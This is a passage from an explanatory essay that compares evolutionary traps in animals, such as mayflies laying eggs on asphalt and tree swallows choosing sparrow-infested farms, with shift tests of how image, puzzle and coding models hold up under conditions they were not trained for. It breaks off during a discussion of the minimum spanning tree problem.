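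The two-cue network shows why. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are equal in every training case and the right output is their common value. Any weights that add up to 1 then give perfect answers. If conditions change so that x₂ = −x₁ while x₁ remains correct, weights of 1 and 0 still give the right output, weights of 0 and 1 give its opposite, and weights of ½ and ½ give zero. No test drawn from the old conditions, however large, could have distinguished these three networks.

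D'Amour and colleagues found the same thing in practice. They trained many copies of a standard image classifier that differed only in their random starting point. The copies were almost equally accurate on ordinary test images, but their accuracy varied much more on distorted images, such as pixelated ones. Changing the training method can have a larger effect. Pezeshki and colleagues trained networks to recognise ten kinds of object, with and without a penalty meant to counteract starvation. Accuracy on ordinary test images was 92.9 per cent with the penalty and 92.8 per cent without it. On images with small alterations chosen to cause mistakes, accuracy was 67.7 per cent with the penalty and 30.1 per cent without it.

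A good test score shows that the training procedure works under the test conditions, but it gives developers little information about which of the equally good solutions they have. Retraining the same system can produce a different one.

### Fitting densely sampled data

Some neuroscientists think it is a mistake to look for underlying rules. In their view, known as direct fit, brains and large networks have so many adjustable connections, and learn from so many varied examples, that they don't need a compact description of how the world works. They interpolate, handling each new case based on the most similar examples they have met. These neuroscientists think natural selection works the same way, fitting organisms to their surroundings without modeling those surroundings.

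The defenders of this view illustrate it with a network of about 180,600 weights, trained on 10,000 points from a sine wave between −5 and 5. For new points inside that range, the network was as accurate as the true formula. Outside it, the network's predictions bore no relation to the wave. The defenders accept this limit but argue that it rarely matters, because with rich experience most new situations lie between old ones.

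That is a fair description of why many systems work as well as they do. It also defines robustness clearly, as reliability within the range the system has sampled. It is hard to know when the sampling is dense enough. If covering one property of a scene takes ten values, covering six properties that vary independently takes a million combinations. A change in conditions often introduces combinations that used to be rare, which weakens the usual answer that most combinations never occur in real scenes.

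The coloured digits illustrate the objection. Training included red and green versions of every digit, and the test pictures differed only in the proportions, yet the network failed. Pezeshki and colleagues saw the same thing when a network had to sort photographs of celebrities by hair colour. Only 1,387 of the 162,000 training pictures showed blond men. Accuracy averaged 94.6 per cent but was 40.4 per cent for blond men, the worst group. These men were inside the sampled range by any ordinary measure. The network had treated them as similar to dark-haired men because its training had made sex a more useful guide to similarity than hair colour.

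Interpolation depends on a measure of which cases are similar, and training shapes that measure only as far as needed to reduce the loss. Dense sampling can therefore substitute for learning the rule only if it includes the combinations for which the rule and its shortcuts give different answers, and includes them often enough to affect the weights. Networks can also do more than interpolate. Some trained on small arithmetic problems have learned a procedure that works for cases they never saw.

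## Look at how animals fare in surroundings they did not evolve for

Animals show how well a rule shaped by one set of conditions works in another. People have changed the surroundings of many species within a few generations by introducing roads, lamps, pesticides and imported plants, and selection has had little time to respond. Some animals now make choices that kill them or their young, while others do better than before.

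### What counts as a trap

A bird choosing a nest site in April cannot know how much food there will be in June, so it relies on a cue, such as fresh green leaves, that used to go with plentiful insects. If the surroundings change, the same cue can lead the bird to prefer a worse site to better ones within reach. Biologists call this kind of error, in any choice an animal makes, an evolutionary trap. When the choice is where to live, they also call it an ecological trap. These traps arise by accident, unlike the false signals some species use to deceive others.

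Robertson and Hutto (2006), in *A Framework for Understanding Ecological Traps and an Evaluation of Existing Evidence*, write that to identify an ecological trap, a study must show that animals choose one habitat at least as readily as another available to them, and that those settling in the first survive or breed less well. The trap is severe if the animals prefer the worse habitat, and an equal-preference trap if they don't distinguish between the two.

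*Ecological traps* (Krams, Krama and colleagues, 2021) describes an equal-preference trap in the pine forests of Latvia, where foresters put up nest boxes to attract birds that eat insect pests. The researchers hung 72 boxes in patches that sawfly larvae had stripped of needles and 60 in healthy forest nearby. Great tits moved into 47 per cent of the boxes in the damaged patches and 52 per cent in the healthy forest, and laid clutches of similar size in both. But the damaged trees held fewer larvae for the chicks to eat, and a smaller share of the young there fledged. No pairs in the damaged patches laid a second clutch, compared with 58.6 per cent in the healthy forest.

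### Polarised light and beer bottles

Many aquatic insects find water by looking for horizontally polarised light, which is light whose waves vibrate mainly from side to side. Smooth, flat surfaces reflect light of this kind, and in nature nearly all such surfaces are water. The strength of the cue is the degree of polarisation,

P = (H − V) / (H + V)

where H is the brightness of the horizontally polarised light and V that of the vertically polarised light. Suppose a pond sends an insect 6 units of H and 3 of V, so that P is 0.33. Some of the V is light that entered the water and came back up. A dark road returns very little light from below its surface, so it might send 4 units of H and 1 of V. The road is dimmer than the pond, but its P is 0.6. An insect that flies towards the highest P will choose the road.

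In field experiments by Kriska and colleagues, which Robertson and Hutto review, some kinds of asphalt attracted mayflies much more strongly than the surface of a pond or stream. The mayflies laid their eggs on the asphalt, and all the eggs died. Dragonflies prefer pools of crude or waste oil to nearby water, and the oil traps and kills them. These cases meet the full test because the experimenters offered the insects a choice, water was available, and the surface they preferred killed them or all their eggs.

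*Trojan Females and Judas Goats* (Robertson, Ostfeld and Keesing, 2017) adds solar panels and dark glass buildings to the list of surfaces and describes how two misleading cues can combine. Aquatic insects that fly at night steer by the moon, so lamps attract them, and they prefer to lay eggs on polarising surfaces that have a lamp above them. Lamps and asphalt never occurred together while these responses were evolving, so selection could not prevent the responses from combining.

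Males of the giant Australian jewel beetle *Julodimorpha bakewelli* try to mate with brown beer bottles. They appear to recognise females by size, colour and texture, and the bottles are brown, feel roughly right, and are much larger than any female. Green bottles of the same size do not attract them, so size alone is not enough. Robertson and colleagues infer that each cue must reach a threshold before a male responds. Beyond that threshold, males seem to prefer larger objects.

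Both the road and the bottle are supernormal stimuli, exaggerated versions of a natural cue that produce a stronger response than the cue itself. A rule with no upper limit on size did the beetles' ancestors no harm, because the largest brown, beetle-textured object they ever met was a large female. The harm to the beetles is harder to measure than the mayflies' dead eggs, since a male that courts a bottle loses time and energy but may still find a female later.

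### How many traps biologists have proved

Robertson and Hutto searched the literature from 1969 to 2005 and found 45 papers that claimed to show an ecological trap or that other authors had cited as showing one. Only five met all three requirements, and two of those were weak because they compared only one plot of each habitat. Most of the 45 failed on preference, which only eight measured acceptably. Eighteen inferred preference from crowding, but a poor habitat can be crowded because dominant animals have driven others out of the good one. Five of the eight papers that measured preference acceptably showed a trap, so the low total may reflect the studies' methods more than the animals' behaviour.

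Hale and Swearer (2016), in a review also called *Ecological traps*, repeated the exercise on a larger scale. *Ecological traps in bees and butterflies* (Horstmann, 2021) reports that 29 of their 127 publications proved a trap. Most of the 29 concerned birds. Eight concerned insects, and in seven of those the trap was misleading light that attracted aquatic species. Horstmann also found ten studies on bees and butterflies, but only one met the full test, a study from Oregon that Hale and Swearer had already counted. Conservationists there had restored wetlands and planted them with the one plant on which a rare local butterfly lays its eggs. The plants were easier to see there than in the overgrown dry areas, so the butterflies laid more eggs on them. The wetlands then flooded, and eggs there survived at about a seventh of the rate of eggs on dry ground.

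Robertson, Ostfeld and Keesing searched more widely, for evolutionary traps of every kind. Of the 594 papers they identified, 44 clearly demonstrated a trap and 27 had data that could be pooled. They measured harm with Hedges' g, the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread within a group. The pooled value was 1.3 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.0 to 1.7). If breeding success follows a bell curve, a g of 1.3 means the average animal in a trap does worse than about 90 per cent of the animals outside it.

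That figure describes proven traps, and a study is more likely to prove a trap when the harm is large. Traps that arose because a cue became stronger, as with asphalt, were significantly more harmful than others. Robertson and colleagues also conclude that severe traps do more harm than equal-preference ones, but this is less certain because their confidence intervals overlap.

### Ten years of tree swallows

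A long field study shows that results can be mixed even within one population. *Nonideal nest box selection by tree swallows breeding in farmlands* (Courtois, Garant and colleagues, 2021) reports on tree swallows in southern Québec from 2009 to 2018. The study used 400 identical nest boxes, ten on each of 40 farms, across about 10,200 square kilometres of land ranging from intensive maize and soybean fields to hay meadows and forest. Fieldworkers checked each box for nest material, eggs and chicks every other day in the breeding season.

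The researchers classed a nest box as most preferred if swallows settled there in the first half of the season and laid at least one egg, less preferred if they settled later, and least preferred if they never laid. They then asked which features of a site were associated with preference, and whether the same features were associated with breeding success.

| Feature of the site | Swallows' preference | Breeding success |
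|---|---|---|
| Forest within 100 metres | Avoided | Late settlers fledged a smaller share of their chicks |
| Hay and pasture in open country | Preferred | Higher |
| Water and wetland within 10 kilometres | No clear preference | Early settlers fledged a larger share |
| Many insects in early May | Preferred | No relation |
| Many house sparrows on the farm | Preferred | Complete hatching failure more likely |
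| Many swallows on the farm last year | Preferred | More hatchlings for early settlers, a smaller share fledged for late ones |
| Many chicks fledged per nest last year | Preferred | Slightly smaller share fledged for early settlers, larger for late ones |

The birds judged forest and pasture well. Their preference for places with many spring insects did not help them, because the number of insects in early May poorly predicted the number when the chicks needed feeding. The average correlation was only 0.29, and on some farms it was negative.

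House sparrows produced the clearest mismatch. They compete with swallows for nest boxes, sometimes killing adult swallows and destroying their eggs. Yet when sparrow density was one standard deviation higher, the odds of a box being in a higher category of swallow preference rose by about 30 per cent, while the odds of complete hatching failure rose by about a quarter. Courtois and colleagues suggest that other hole-nesting birds used to be a sign of a good site, because the swallows' native competitors, such as chickadees, were less aggressive than house sparrows, which arrived from Europe only in the 1850s.

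This evidence suggests a trap but does not prove one. The researchers observed where the birds settled and did not offer them controlled choices, so some unmeasured feature of farms might attract both species. They also tracked breeding success only until the chicks left the nest. Courtois and colleagues describe the trap as potential, and say that relying on several cues at once may protect the swallows from a severe one.

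### Why the counts give no base rate

Dividing 29 by 127 does not show how often an animal in new surroundings falls into a trap, because researchers tend to study species that are already declining or behaving oddly, and they study some places far more than others. Swearer, Morris and colleagues note in *An overview of ecological traps in marine ecosystems* that marine scientists have so far given traps little attention. Journals may also favour studies that find harm. Sanllorente, Blanco-Urdillo and colleagues (2025) found strong evidence in *A systematic review and meta-analysis on urban arthropod diversity* that research on insects and their relatives in cities is more likely to be published when it reports harm.

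Traps are hard to prove, though, which lowers the count. Suppose 1,000 species encounter a new condition and it traps 50 of them, or 5 per cent. Researchers study 20 of the trapped species and 10 of the others. If they can prove half of the traps they study, 10 of their 30 studies report a trap, or 33 per cent. If they can prove only one in ten, 2 of the 30 do, or 7 per cent.

Horstmann argues that traps are hard to prove and perhaps not rare. But proper tests show that some suspected traps are not traps. Swicegood, Ellison and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting ecological traps in human‐altered landscapes*, expected to find a trap for the thick-billed longspur, a declining prairie bird that also nests in Montana crop fields, where farm machinery can destroy its nests. Over two years and 222 nests, they found that the birds settled in crops and native grassland at similar times, and that nests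 survived about equally well in both.

### Animals that cope

Cities may act more as safe habitats for animals than as traps. Zuñiga-Palacios and colleagues (2021) found this overall when they pooled 646 measurements of preference and fitness from 38 papers on urban wildlife, covering 29 species in 47 urban areas. Many of the species preferred the more urban sites and did as well there as elsewhere, or better. The results varied greatly between studies, and the sample probably favours species that do well in cities, because a species that cannot live in a city at all leaves few animals there to measure.

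Introduced plants have similarly mixed effects on breeding birds. Stinson and Pejchar (2017) reviewed studies of these effects and found that only 15 per cent of the measured responses were statistically significant, and three-quarters of those were harmful. Of the articles that looked for ecological traps, 39 per cent found evidence of one.

Some species do very well in places where they did not evolve. In the Québec study, house sparrows occupied 16.6 per cent of the nest boxes in an average year. Feral goats multiplied so much on three Galápagos islands that a campaign to eradicate them had to remove more than 230,000. The goats had not evolved for those islands in particular, but they could eat the plants and their existing habits worked there.

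Animals often respond correctly in new surroundings because the old cues still work. Greggor and colleagues (2019), in *Challenges of Learning to Escape Evolutionary Traps*, give the example of Australian bush rats, which react more strongly to an unfamiliar predator the more closely it is related to one they know. Evolving among many kinds of predator, which is comparable to training a model on varied data, should also make prey more likely to flee from a new one.

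A population that does well after one change can still fail after the next. Horstmann describes a population of the butterfly *Euphydryas editha* in a meadow in western North America, where its caterpillars survived better on an introduced plantain than on their original food plant. When people stopped managing the meadow, the vegetation changed. The butterflies kept following a cue that no longer indicated a good site, and the population died out.

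### When learning helps

Learning, unlike selection, can correct a bad rule within an animal's lifetime. But Greggor and colleagues argue that many traps prevent learning. To learn, an animal has to notice the cue, respond, experience the result and connect the result with what it did. It also has to survive the mistake and get another chance. A mayfly that lays its eggs on a road never finds out that they died, and a frog that leaves its eggs in a pond is gone by the time the pond dries up.

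Animals can learn from mistakes that they survive and easily recognise. The northern quoll, an Australian marsupial, can survive eating a small cane toad and learns from it to avoid large ones, which carry enough poison to kill it. Learning can also make a trap worse. Gannets learn to follow fishing boats for discarded fish, which are an easy meal for an adult but poor food for chicks. Because the harm comes later than the reward, experience strengthens the habit. An animal's ability to learn therefore only weakly predicts whether it will escape a trap. Greggor and colleagues point out that even humans fall into traps, for example through their appetite for sugar and fat.

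A history of variable rewards can also delay learning. If an option used to give irregular rewards that were good on average, an animal may treat a series of bad results as bad luck and keep trying.

The opposite mistake is to avoid something new that would be beneficial, and an animal that never tries it cannot discover the error. Whether it is worth trying depends on how fast conditions change. Suppose a familiar food always yields 5 units of energy per meal, while an unfamiliar one yields 10 in good periods and nothing in bad ones, and one period in five is good. The unfamiliar food averages only 2 units per meal, but an animal can try it once at the start of each period and continue only if it is good. If each period lasts 20 meals, the animal gains 5 extra units at every meal in good periods and loses 5 units at one meal in bad periods. Compared with always eating the familiar food,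 it gains an average of 20 − 4 = 16 units per period. If periods last only two meals, the same policy loses an average of 2 units per period (2 − 4 = −2). Animals from fast-changing or dangerous surroundings may therefore have evolved not to experiment, and may miss new foods that are safe.

When individuals cannot learn, the population may still evolve. Red-legged frogs took about 70 years to evolve to avoid the introduced bullfrog, which harms their tadpoles by competing with them. *How the type of anthropogenic change alters the consequences of ecological traps* (Fletcher, Orrock and Robertson, 2012) found in a mathematical model that rapid evolution could save many populations from extinction. It also found that traps were more likely to cause extinction when they arose from the deterioration of existing habitat than when they were in newly added habitat. Evolution can help only if enough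 animals survive for long enough and some already differ in how they respond to the cue.

### The digger wasp and the cricket

A well-known story about the digger wasp *Sphex* shows how easily a single test can mislead people about what an animal can do. The wasp paralyses a cricket as food for her young, drags it to her burrow, leaves it at the entrance and goes inside briefly before pulling it in. In 1879 the French naturalist Henri Fabre reported moving the cricket a few inches away while the wasp was inside. She came out, brought the cricket back to the entrance and went in alone again. He did this forty times with the same wasp, and she never pulled the cricket straight in.

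The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter quoted a version of the story in *Scientific American* in 1982 and coined the word "sphexish" for mindless routine that looks intelligent. The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the story for about thirty years, notably to express the fear that humans might be sphexish too, only less obviously. Both took the story from the engineer Dean Wooldridge, who had told it in two books of the 1960s without naming Fabre.

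Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, traced it back and found that Fabre's own results were mixed. In a second colony of the same species, the wasps dragged the cricket straight in after a few attempts. In a third colony, they fell for the trick every time. Wooldridge's probable source, a popular biology book of 1931, had also reported an American wasp that broke the routine, in the very paragraph that tells the story. Keijzer collected the later tests as well:

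| Published | Wasps tested | Result when the experimenter kept moving the prey |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | One American *Sphex* | Pulled the prey straight in after about four repeats on two days and seven on another |
| 1941 | *Ammophila adriaansei* | Up to 20 repeats before breaking the routine |
| 1959 | *Ammophila sabulosa* | No more than three or four repeats |
| 1985 | 31 American *Sphex* | 12 repeated the visit all 15 times, 10 broke the routine, 5 gave up looking for the prey, 4 did not finish for other reasons |

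Some wasps do keep repeating the routine, as 12 of the 31 did throughout the largest test. But the behaviour varies between species, colonies and individuals, and testing only Fabre's second colony would have led to the opposite conclusion from testing only his first. Jane Brockmann, who ran the 1985 test, thought the repetition was almost certainly an adaptation, because prey can easily get stuck if the wasp pulls it in backwards without this preparation. Wasps of some other species use the visit to turn round inside the burrow, so they would have to learn a new movement to skip it.

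The cricket test also covers only a small part of what these wasps do. A female *Ammophila adriaansei*, a species that repeated its routine up to 20 times in that test, looks after several nests at once. The biologist Gerard Baerends and his wife replaced the burrows of this species with plaster nests so that they could change the contents. The female inspects each nest, and if they have added or removed caterpillars, she adjusts how many she brings later that day and even the next day.

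## Test the model on conditions it was not trained for

The study of tree swallows took ten seasons, but developers can test a trained network under new conditions in an afternoon. They can also change one condition at a time and repeat the test on another network. These shift tests provide the most direct evidence of robustness, but they can mislead, mainly because it is hard to be sure that the conditions are new to the model.

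### Building and reading a shift test

A tester needs two sets of cases with known right answers. One is a set of ordinary held-out cases, and the other differs from it in a stated way that leaves the right answers unchanged. For example, a photograph of a dog still shows a dog with artificial fog added.

Some testers build the second set by repeating the original collection procedure with new pictures, which produces small, unintended differences. Others digitally distort the original pictures, or gather cases from later years or other places. One test of satellite-image classifiers uses training pictures from 2002 to 2013 and test pictures from 2016 to 2018.

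The drop in accuracy between the two sets is hard to interpret on its own. If a network scores 95 per cent on the first set and 80 per cent on the second, it may be relying on a shortcut, or the new pictures may be harder for any observer. Testing many networks, or people, on the same two sets helps to distinguish between these explanations.

### Accuracy on the line

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) made this comparison by training more than 3,000 models of many kinds, testing each on ordinary and shifted cases, and plotting one accuracy against the other. To keep the plotted points from bunching up near 100 per cent, they first converted each accuracy with the probit function, Φ⁻¹, which gives the point on a standard bell curve that has that share of the area to its left. An accuracy of 50 per cent becomes 0, and 84 per cent becomes about 1.

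For most of the shifts, the points fell almost exactly on a straight line. In the table, R² is the share of the variation in shifted accuracy that the line accounts for.

| Training pictures | New conditions | R² | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small pictures of ten kinds of object) | A new collection of similar pictures | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 | Artificial fog | 0.990 | 790 |
| ImageNet (a large collection of labelled photographs) | A new collection made by the same procedure | 0.996 | 219 |
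| Satellite images | Later years, scored on the worst region | 0.984 | 162 |
| Wildlife cameras, models first trained on ImageNet | Cameras in other places | 0.881 | 66 |
| Wildlife cameras, models trained from scratch | Cameras in other places | 0.536 | 63 |

On CIFAR-10, methods far older than modern networks followed the same line. Longer training, more data of the same kind and different settings moved a model along the line but not off it. Earlier theory had not predicted this. It limited the gap between the two accuracies by a measure of how much the two distributions differed, which allowed equally accurate models to differ widely under shift.

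The finding was encouraging because whatever improved ordinary accuracy also improved accuracy under shift. But accuracy under shift was often well below ordinary accuracy, and these changes to training did not raise it beyond what ordinary accuracy predicted.

Miller and colleagues also found shifts with no clear linear relationship between ordinary accuracy and accuracy under the new conditions. In one, they trained models to detect breast cancer in tissue slides from some hospitals and tested them on slides from another, where staining and imaging differed. Models with 95 per cent ordinary accuracy scored from about 50 per cent, no better than guessing, to 95 per cent on the new slides. The spread remained wide after the researchers averaged each model over ten training runs. Training on deliberately altered copies of the pictures reduced it but did not remove it. Adding random noise to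 CIFAR-10 pictures also broke the linear pattern, as did one way of dividing up the wildlife photographs.

The hospital result is an extreme case of the underspecification that D'Amour and colleagues described. If models' accuracy under a shift follows a line when plotted against their ordinary accuracy, a developer can use that line to estimate a new model's accuracy under the shift. Otherwise, the developer has to test that particular network, and may not know which case applies until they have tested several models.

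### Effective robustness

The line also serves as a baseline. Effective robustness is the amount by which a model beats it:

effective robustness = accuracy under shift − accuracy the line predicts from ordinary accuracy.

Here is an example in which all the numbers are invented. Suppose the line for some shift is

Φ⁻¹(predicted accuracy under shift) = Φ⁻¹(ordinary accuracy) − 0.5.

For a model with 90 per cent ordinary accuracy, Φ⁻¹(0.90) is 1.28. Subtracting 0.5 leaves 0.78, which converts back to 78.3 per cent.

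| Model (invented) | Ordinary accuracy | Predicted under shift | Actual under shift | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80.0 | 63.4 | 70.0 | +6.6 |
| B | 90.0 | 78.3 | 78.3 | 0.0 |
| C | 95.0 | 87.4 | 85.0 | −2.4 |

C gives the most correct answers under this shift, so a developer choosing among these models for use in those conditions should take C. A researcher looking for better training methods should study A, because something about it made its accuracy drop less than usual.

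This comparison assumes that all the models learned from the same distribution. Suppose model A had instead trained on hundreds of millions of web pictures, many of them similar to the shifted test set. The test would then not be much of a shift for A, and its 6.6 points might reflect only that similarity. In experiments by Miller and colleagues, models first trained on ImageNet fell on a different line for the wildlife cameras but on the same line for satellite images. Because a positive effective robustness may come from the training data, anyone comparing models needs to know what each one trained on.

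Both accuracies are also averages, which can hide which answers changed. If accuracy falls from 90 to 85 per cent, a model may have started failing on 5 per cent of the images, or it may have started failing on 12 per cent and corrected its answers on 7 per cent. *What Paired Evaluations Reveal Under Visual Perturbations* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares the answers of 44 image classifiers on the same images before and after they were altered.

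They also used matched pictures to decide where to use a limited number of physical tests, in which someone photographs a picture from a screen or a print. For each classifier, they ranked the pictures by the probability it assigned to the right answer under artificial distortions. On average, the fifth with the lowest probabilities contained 67 per cent of the later failures on mild screen photographs and 45 per cent of those on prints. When they instead ranked the pictures by the classifier's confidence on the undistorted versions, the riskiest fifth contained 58 and 36 per cent.

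### When the new conditions are not new

For years the standard shift test for image classifiers was ImageNet-C, which adds blur, noise, fog and compression damage to ImageNet pictures. That made sense when models were trained only on ImageNet. Many are now trained on web collections such as LAION-400M, which has about 400 million pictures. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) searched LAION-400M for the ImageNet-C distortions and easily found similar pictures. A high score on ImageNet-C may therefore mean either that a model copes with unfamiliar distortions or that it was trained on many similar ones.

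Li, Klein and colleagues built a replacement from six distortions so artificial that they should be rare even on the web:

| Distortion | Effect on the picture |
|---|---|
| Mosaic | Rebuilds it from small tiles, each a different picture of similar colour |
| Glitched | Shifts segments and colours out of place and adds horizontal lines |
| Vertical lines | Redraws it as bent vertical strokes in the original colours |
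| Geometric shapes | Covers it with overlapping squares, circles and stars |
| Stickers | Pastes pieces of other pictures over it |
| Luminance checkerboard | Changes the brightness of alternate squares in a grid |

The researchers grouped 285 ImageNet classes into 16 everyday categories, such as dog, boat and chair, so that people could take the test too. Each category had 273 pictures, and each picture appeared with every distortion at five strengths, for a total of 131,040 test images. They set the top strength so that either people or a standard vision model could only guess, which gives about 6 per cent accuracy with 16 categories.

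They checked in three ways that these images were less familiar to web-trained models than those of ImageNet-C. The first was the search of LAION. The second compared difficulty. Average accuracy stayed near or above 60 per cent on a 16-category version of ImageNet-C, but was much lower on LAION-C and varied more between models. The third used a network to turn images into numerical features and measured the statistical distance between collections. LAION-C was about 70 units from LAION, and ImageNet-C was about 40.

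The difficulty check is the weakest, because a picture can be hard without being unfamiliar. For example, a photograph that is nine-tenths black is hard for anyone. The distance measure doesn't have this problem, but it depends on the features one network extracts. Together the checks are good evidence that LAION-C is less like the training data than ImageNet-C is, though they cannot rule out that some similar pictures were in that data.

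The researchers tested 58 vision models, and also GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two general-purpose models from 2024, on a sample of the images. For comparison, 19 students sat in a dark room, saw each picture for 2.5 seconds, and then had two seconds to click a category. They completed 11,400 trials and could earn a cash bonus for good scores.

People outperformed models in earlier tests of this kind, but on LAION-C the best models matched or beat the best human observers. Many models did much worse, and GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro had considerable difficulty, although newer general-purpose models may not. If the distortions really were new to the best models, their success at recognising objects counts against the view that such models succeed only on conditions covered by their training.

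The comparison with people has limits. The students saw each picture only briefly, and the researchers deliberately chose distortions that are hard for humans too. LAION-C will also become a less useful test over time, as ImageNet-C did, because later models may train on its published images or on others made the same way.

### Abstract puzzles at a different size

Contamination is a greater problem for language models, which train on much of the public web. Developers of the leading models rarely publish their full training data, so outsiders cannot check whether a question is new. One remedy is to train a small model further on a known set of problems, then test it on problems that differ in one property.

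*A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks* (Nishat, Lehmann and colleagues, 2026) tests models this way with puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, before and after a hidden transformation, such as stacking all the coloured bars. The model must apply the same transformation to a new grid and get every square right. For each transformation, a program can generate any number of puzzles with different colours, positions and sizes.

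The researchers trained three small models either on grids of at most 15 by 15 squares or on grids larger than 16 by 16, and then tested them on both sizes. The transformations were the same throughout. The models had different architectures, meaning different arrangements of their internal parts. Scores are percentages of puzzles solved:

| Model type | Trained small, tested small | Trained small, tested large | Trained large, tested large | Trained large, tested small |
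|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder-only | 68.5 | 24.3 | 65.0 | 51.4 |
| Mixture-of-experts | 53.1 | 12.7 | 42.4 | 36.4 |
| Encoder-decoder | 64.4 | 5.9 | 33.9 | 45.0 |

All three models lost most of their accuracy when they were trained on small grids and tested on large ones. When they were trained on large grids and tested on small ones, two of them lost much less, and the encoder-decoder model did better on the small grids than on the large ones.

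The models trained on small grids may have learned the transformations and still failed on large grids, because a large grid has more squares to get wrong. If a model gets each square right 99.6 per cent of the time, independently, it solves 67 per cent of 10 by 10 grids but only 20 per cent of 20 by 20 grids, which is close to the drop in the first row. The number of squares cannot explain the whole drop, because the decoder-only model solved 65 per cent of large grids after training on them. Training on small grids did not teach it to be that accurate on large ones.

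Another test used puzzles from ARC-AGI, a well-known benchmark of the same kind. The decoder-only model's score fell from 54.4 per cent on transformations it had trained on to at most 3.5 per cent on these puzzles. They were harder as well as less familiar to the model, so the drop doesn't measure the effect of novelty alone.

The mixture-of-experts model's score on familiar transformations rose from 33.7 to 59.0 per cent when the researchers asked for a short program that performs the transformation rather than for the finished grid. A low score may therefore reflect difficulty writing out the answer as well as difficulty finding the rule.

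These models are tiny by current standards, and the study used only one of each type, so it cannot show that the architecture caused the differences. More generally, it found that a high score on familiar puzzles poorly predicted performance under even a simple shift.

### Obscure programming languages

Large commercial models need a different approach, since outsiders cannot control their training. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) sets 80 familiar programming tasks, such as sorting numbers or counting primes, in five unfamiliar languages invented mostly as jokes or curiosities. Brainfuck has only eight commands. In Whitespace, only spaces, tabs and line breaks have meaning. A program in Shakespeare reads like a play script. The code-sharing site GitHub lists 684,596 projects under Python, but only 2,028 under Brainfuck and 11 under Shakespeare.

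The best models solved all 80 tasks in Python and JavaScript. In the obscure languages, the highest score across all models and prompting methods was 11.2 per cent, even though each prompt included the language's documentation. Including three solved examples in the prompt raised scores by less than one percentage point on average. In the rarest languages, most programs by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 broke the language's rules and never ran. In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, more of its programs ran but gave wrong results.

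Later work complicates this apparently strong support for the sceptical view. Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026), in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, gave models the same tasks in four of the languages, this time as agents that could edit files, run their programs any number of times and study the errors. Each agent had three chances per task to submit a program to hidden tests.

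| Agent | Ordinary software test (SWE-Bench Verified) | Average over four obscure languages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 78.2 | 99.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79.6 | 86.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79.2 | 66.3 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 73.0 | 32.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 73.3 | 24.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 76.8 | 11.3 |

In the earlier study, GPT-5.4 had solved 2.5 per cent of the Brainfuck tasks and none of the Whitespace tasks when it had one attempt and no tools. As an agent, it solved 98.8 per cent of the Brainfuck tasks and all of the Whitespace tasks.

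The strongest agents often wrote Python programs to generate the Brainfuck code, a technique called metaprogramming, instead of writing the unfamiliar language themselves. On one task, Opus first wrote 1,884 characters of Brainfuck by hand, and the program failed. It then wrote a Python program that generated 24,500 characters of Brainfuck, which passed every hidden test. When the researchers banned metaprogramming, Opus fell from 64 solved Brainfuck tasks to 27, and GPT-5.4 from 79 to 29.

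Describing the technique to weaker agents hardly helped them. Giving them working pieces of Python code helped much more. Sonnet went from solving 12 Brainfuck tasks to solving 64, though Haiku went only from 4 to 7.

So the answer depends on which system is tested. The model was fragile on its own when the language changed but robust to that change when it had tools, largely because it then turned an unfamiliar task into a familiar one. How the agent succeeds may not matter to a user who has it, but its success depends on an interpreter that shows whether each attempt worked.

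The six agents also show that the pattern of accuracy on the line need not hold for coding agents. Their ordinary scores lie within 6.6 points of each other, while their scores in the obscure languages span 88.4 points. Kimi had a higher ordinary score than Haiku or GPT-5.4 mini but did worst in the obscure languages. Six agents are too few to establish a trend, and their training data surely differed. Sharma and colleagues claim only that the obscure languages were far rarer than ordinary ones, not that they were completely new to the models.

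### From single skills to whole tasks

A system may also meet familiar operations in a new combination. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied this with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries answers and training makes the successful ones more likely. One version of a small language model practised single operations, such as inserting a number into a list. Another practised whole tasks made up of several operations, such as a series of insertions and deletions.

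The model trained on whole tasks generally improved on single operations too. The model trained on single operations often improved on those but gained little or nothing on whole tasks, especially tasks that mixed different operations. Two other language models showed the same pattern on mixed tasks, as did a small trial in which a model had to call software tools.

He and colleagues explain this with a bound on the chance of failure:

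chance of failing a whole task ≤ C × ε

where ε is the error rate on single operations and C measures how poorly the practice cases cover the situations that arise during a whole task. C is at least as large as the number of steps. With 20 steps and an error rate of 1 per cent, the bound therefore allows up to 20 per cent of whole tasks to fail, even with the best possible coverage.

Poor coverage makes this much worse. Suppose a situation arises in every whole task but makes up only one in a thousand practice cases. A model that always gets it wrong can still score 99.9 per cent in practice but fails every whole task. Conversely, if a mistake in the first operation of a whole task always spoils the final answer, a model that seldom fails whole tasks must seldom get that operation wrong.

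Practising whole tasks had limits too. The model's success fell sharply with length on tasks that required it to work on several branches and then merge the results. Its performance on tasks that called for new skills improved only modestly. Still, anyone who has tested a system's skills separately should also test it on complete tasks, because a system can do well on each skill and fail when it has to combine them.

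### Solving open problems

AI solutions to open problems are the strongest evidence that models generalise, because a model cannot have memorised an answer that nobody had found. One example is the minimum spanning tree problem. The task is to find the cheapest set of cables that connects all the towns in a network, given the cost of a cable between each pair that could be linked.

For decades, researchers wanted a method that makes no random choices and whose running time grows only in proportion to m, the number of possible links. In 1995 Karger, Klein and Tarjan achieved this running time on average, but their method makes random choices. Lecture notes from the University of Illinois describe a method Chazelle published in 2000 as the fastest known without randomness. Its running time grows as m × α, where α grows so slowly that it stays below 5 for any network a computer could store.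 Two years later, Pettie and Ramachandran described a method that is as fast as possible, though its exact running time was unknown. On 10 August 2026, the *Minimum Spanning Tree* page of an online catalogue of open problems still listed as open the question of whether a method without random choices can run in time proportional to m.

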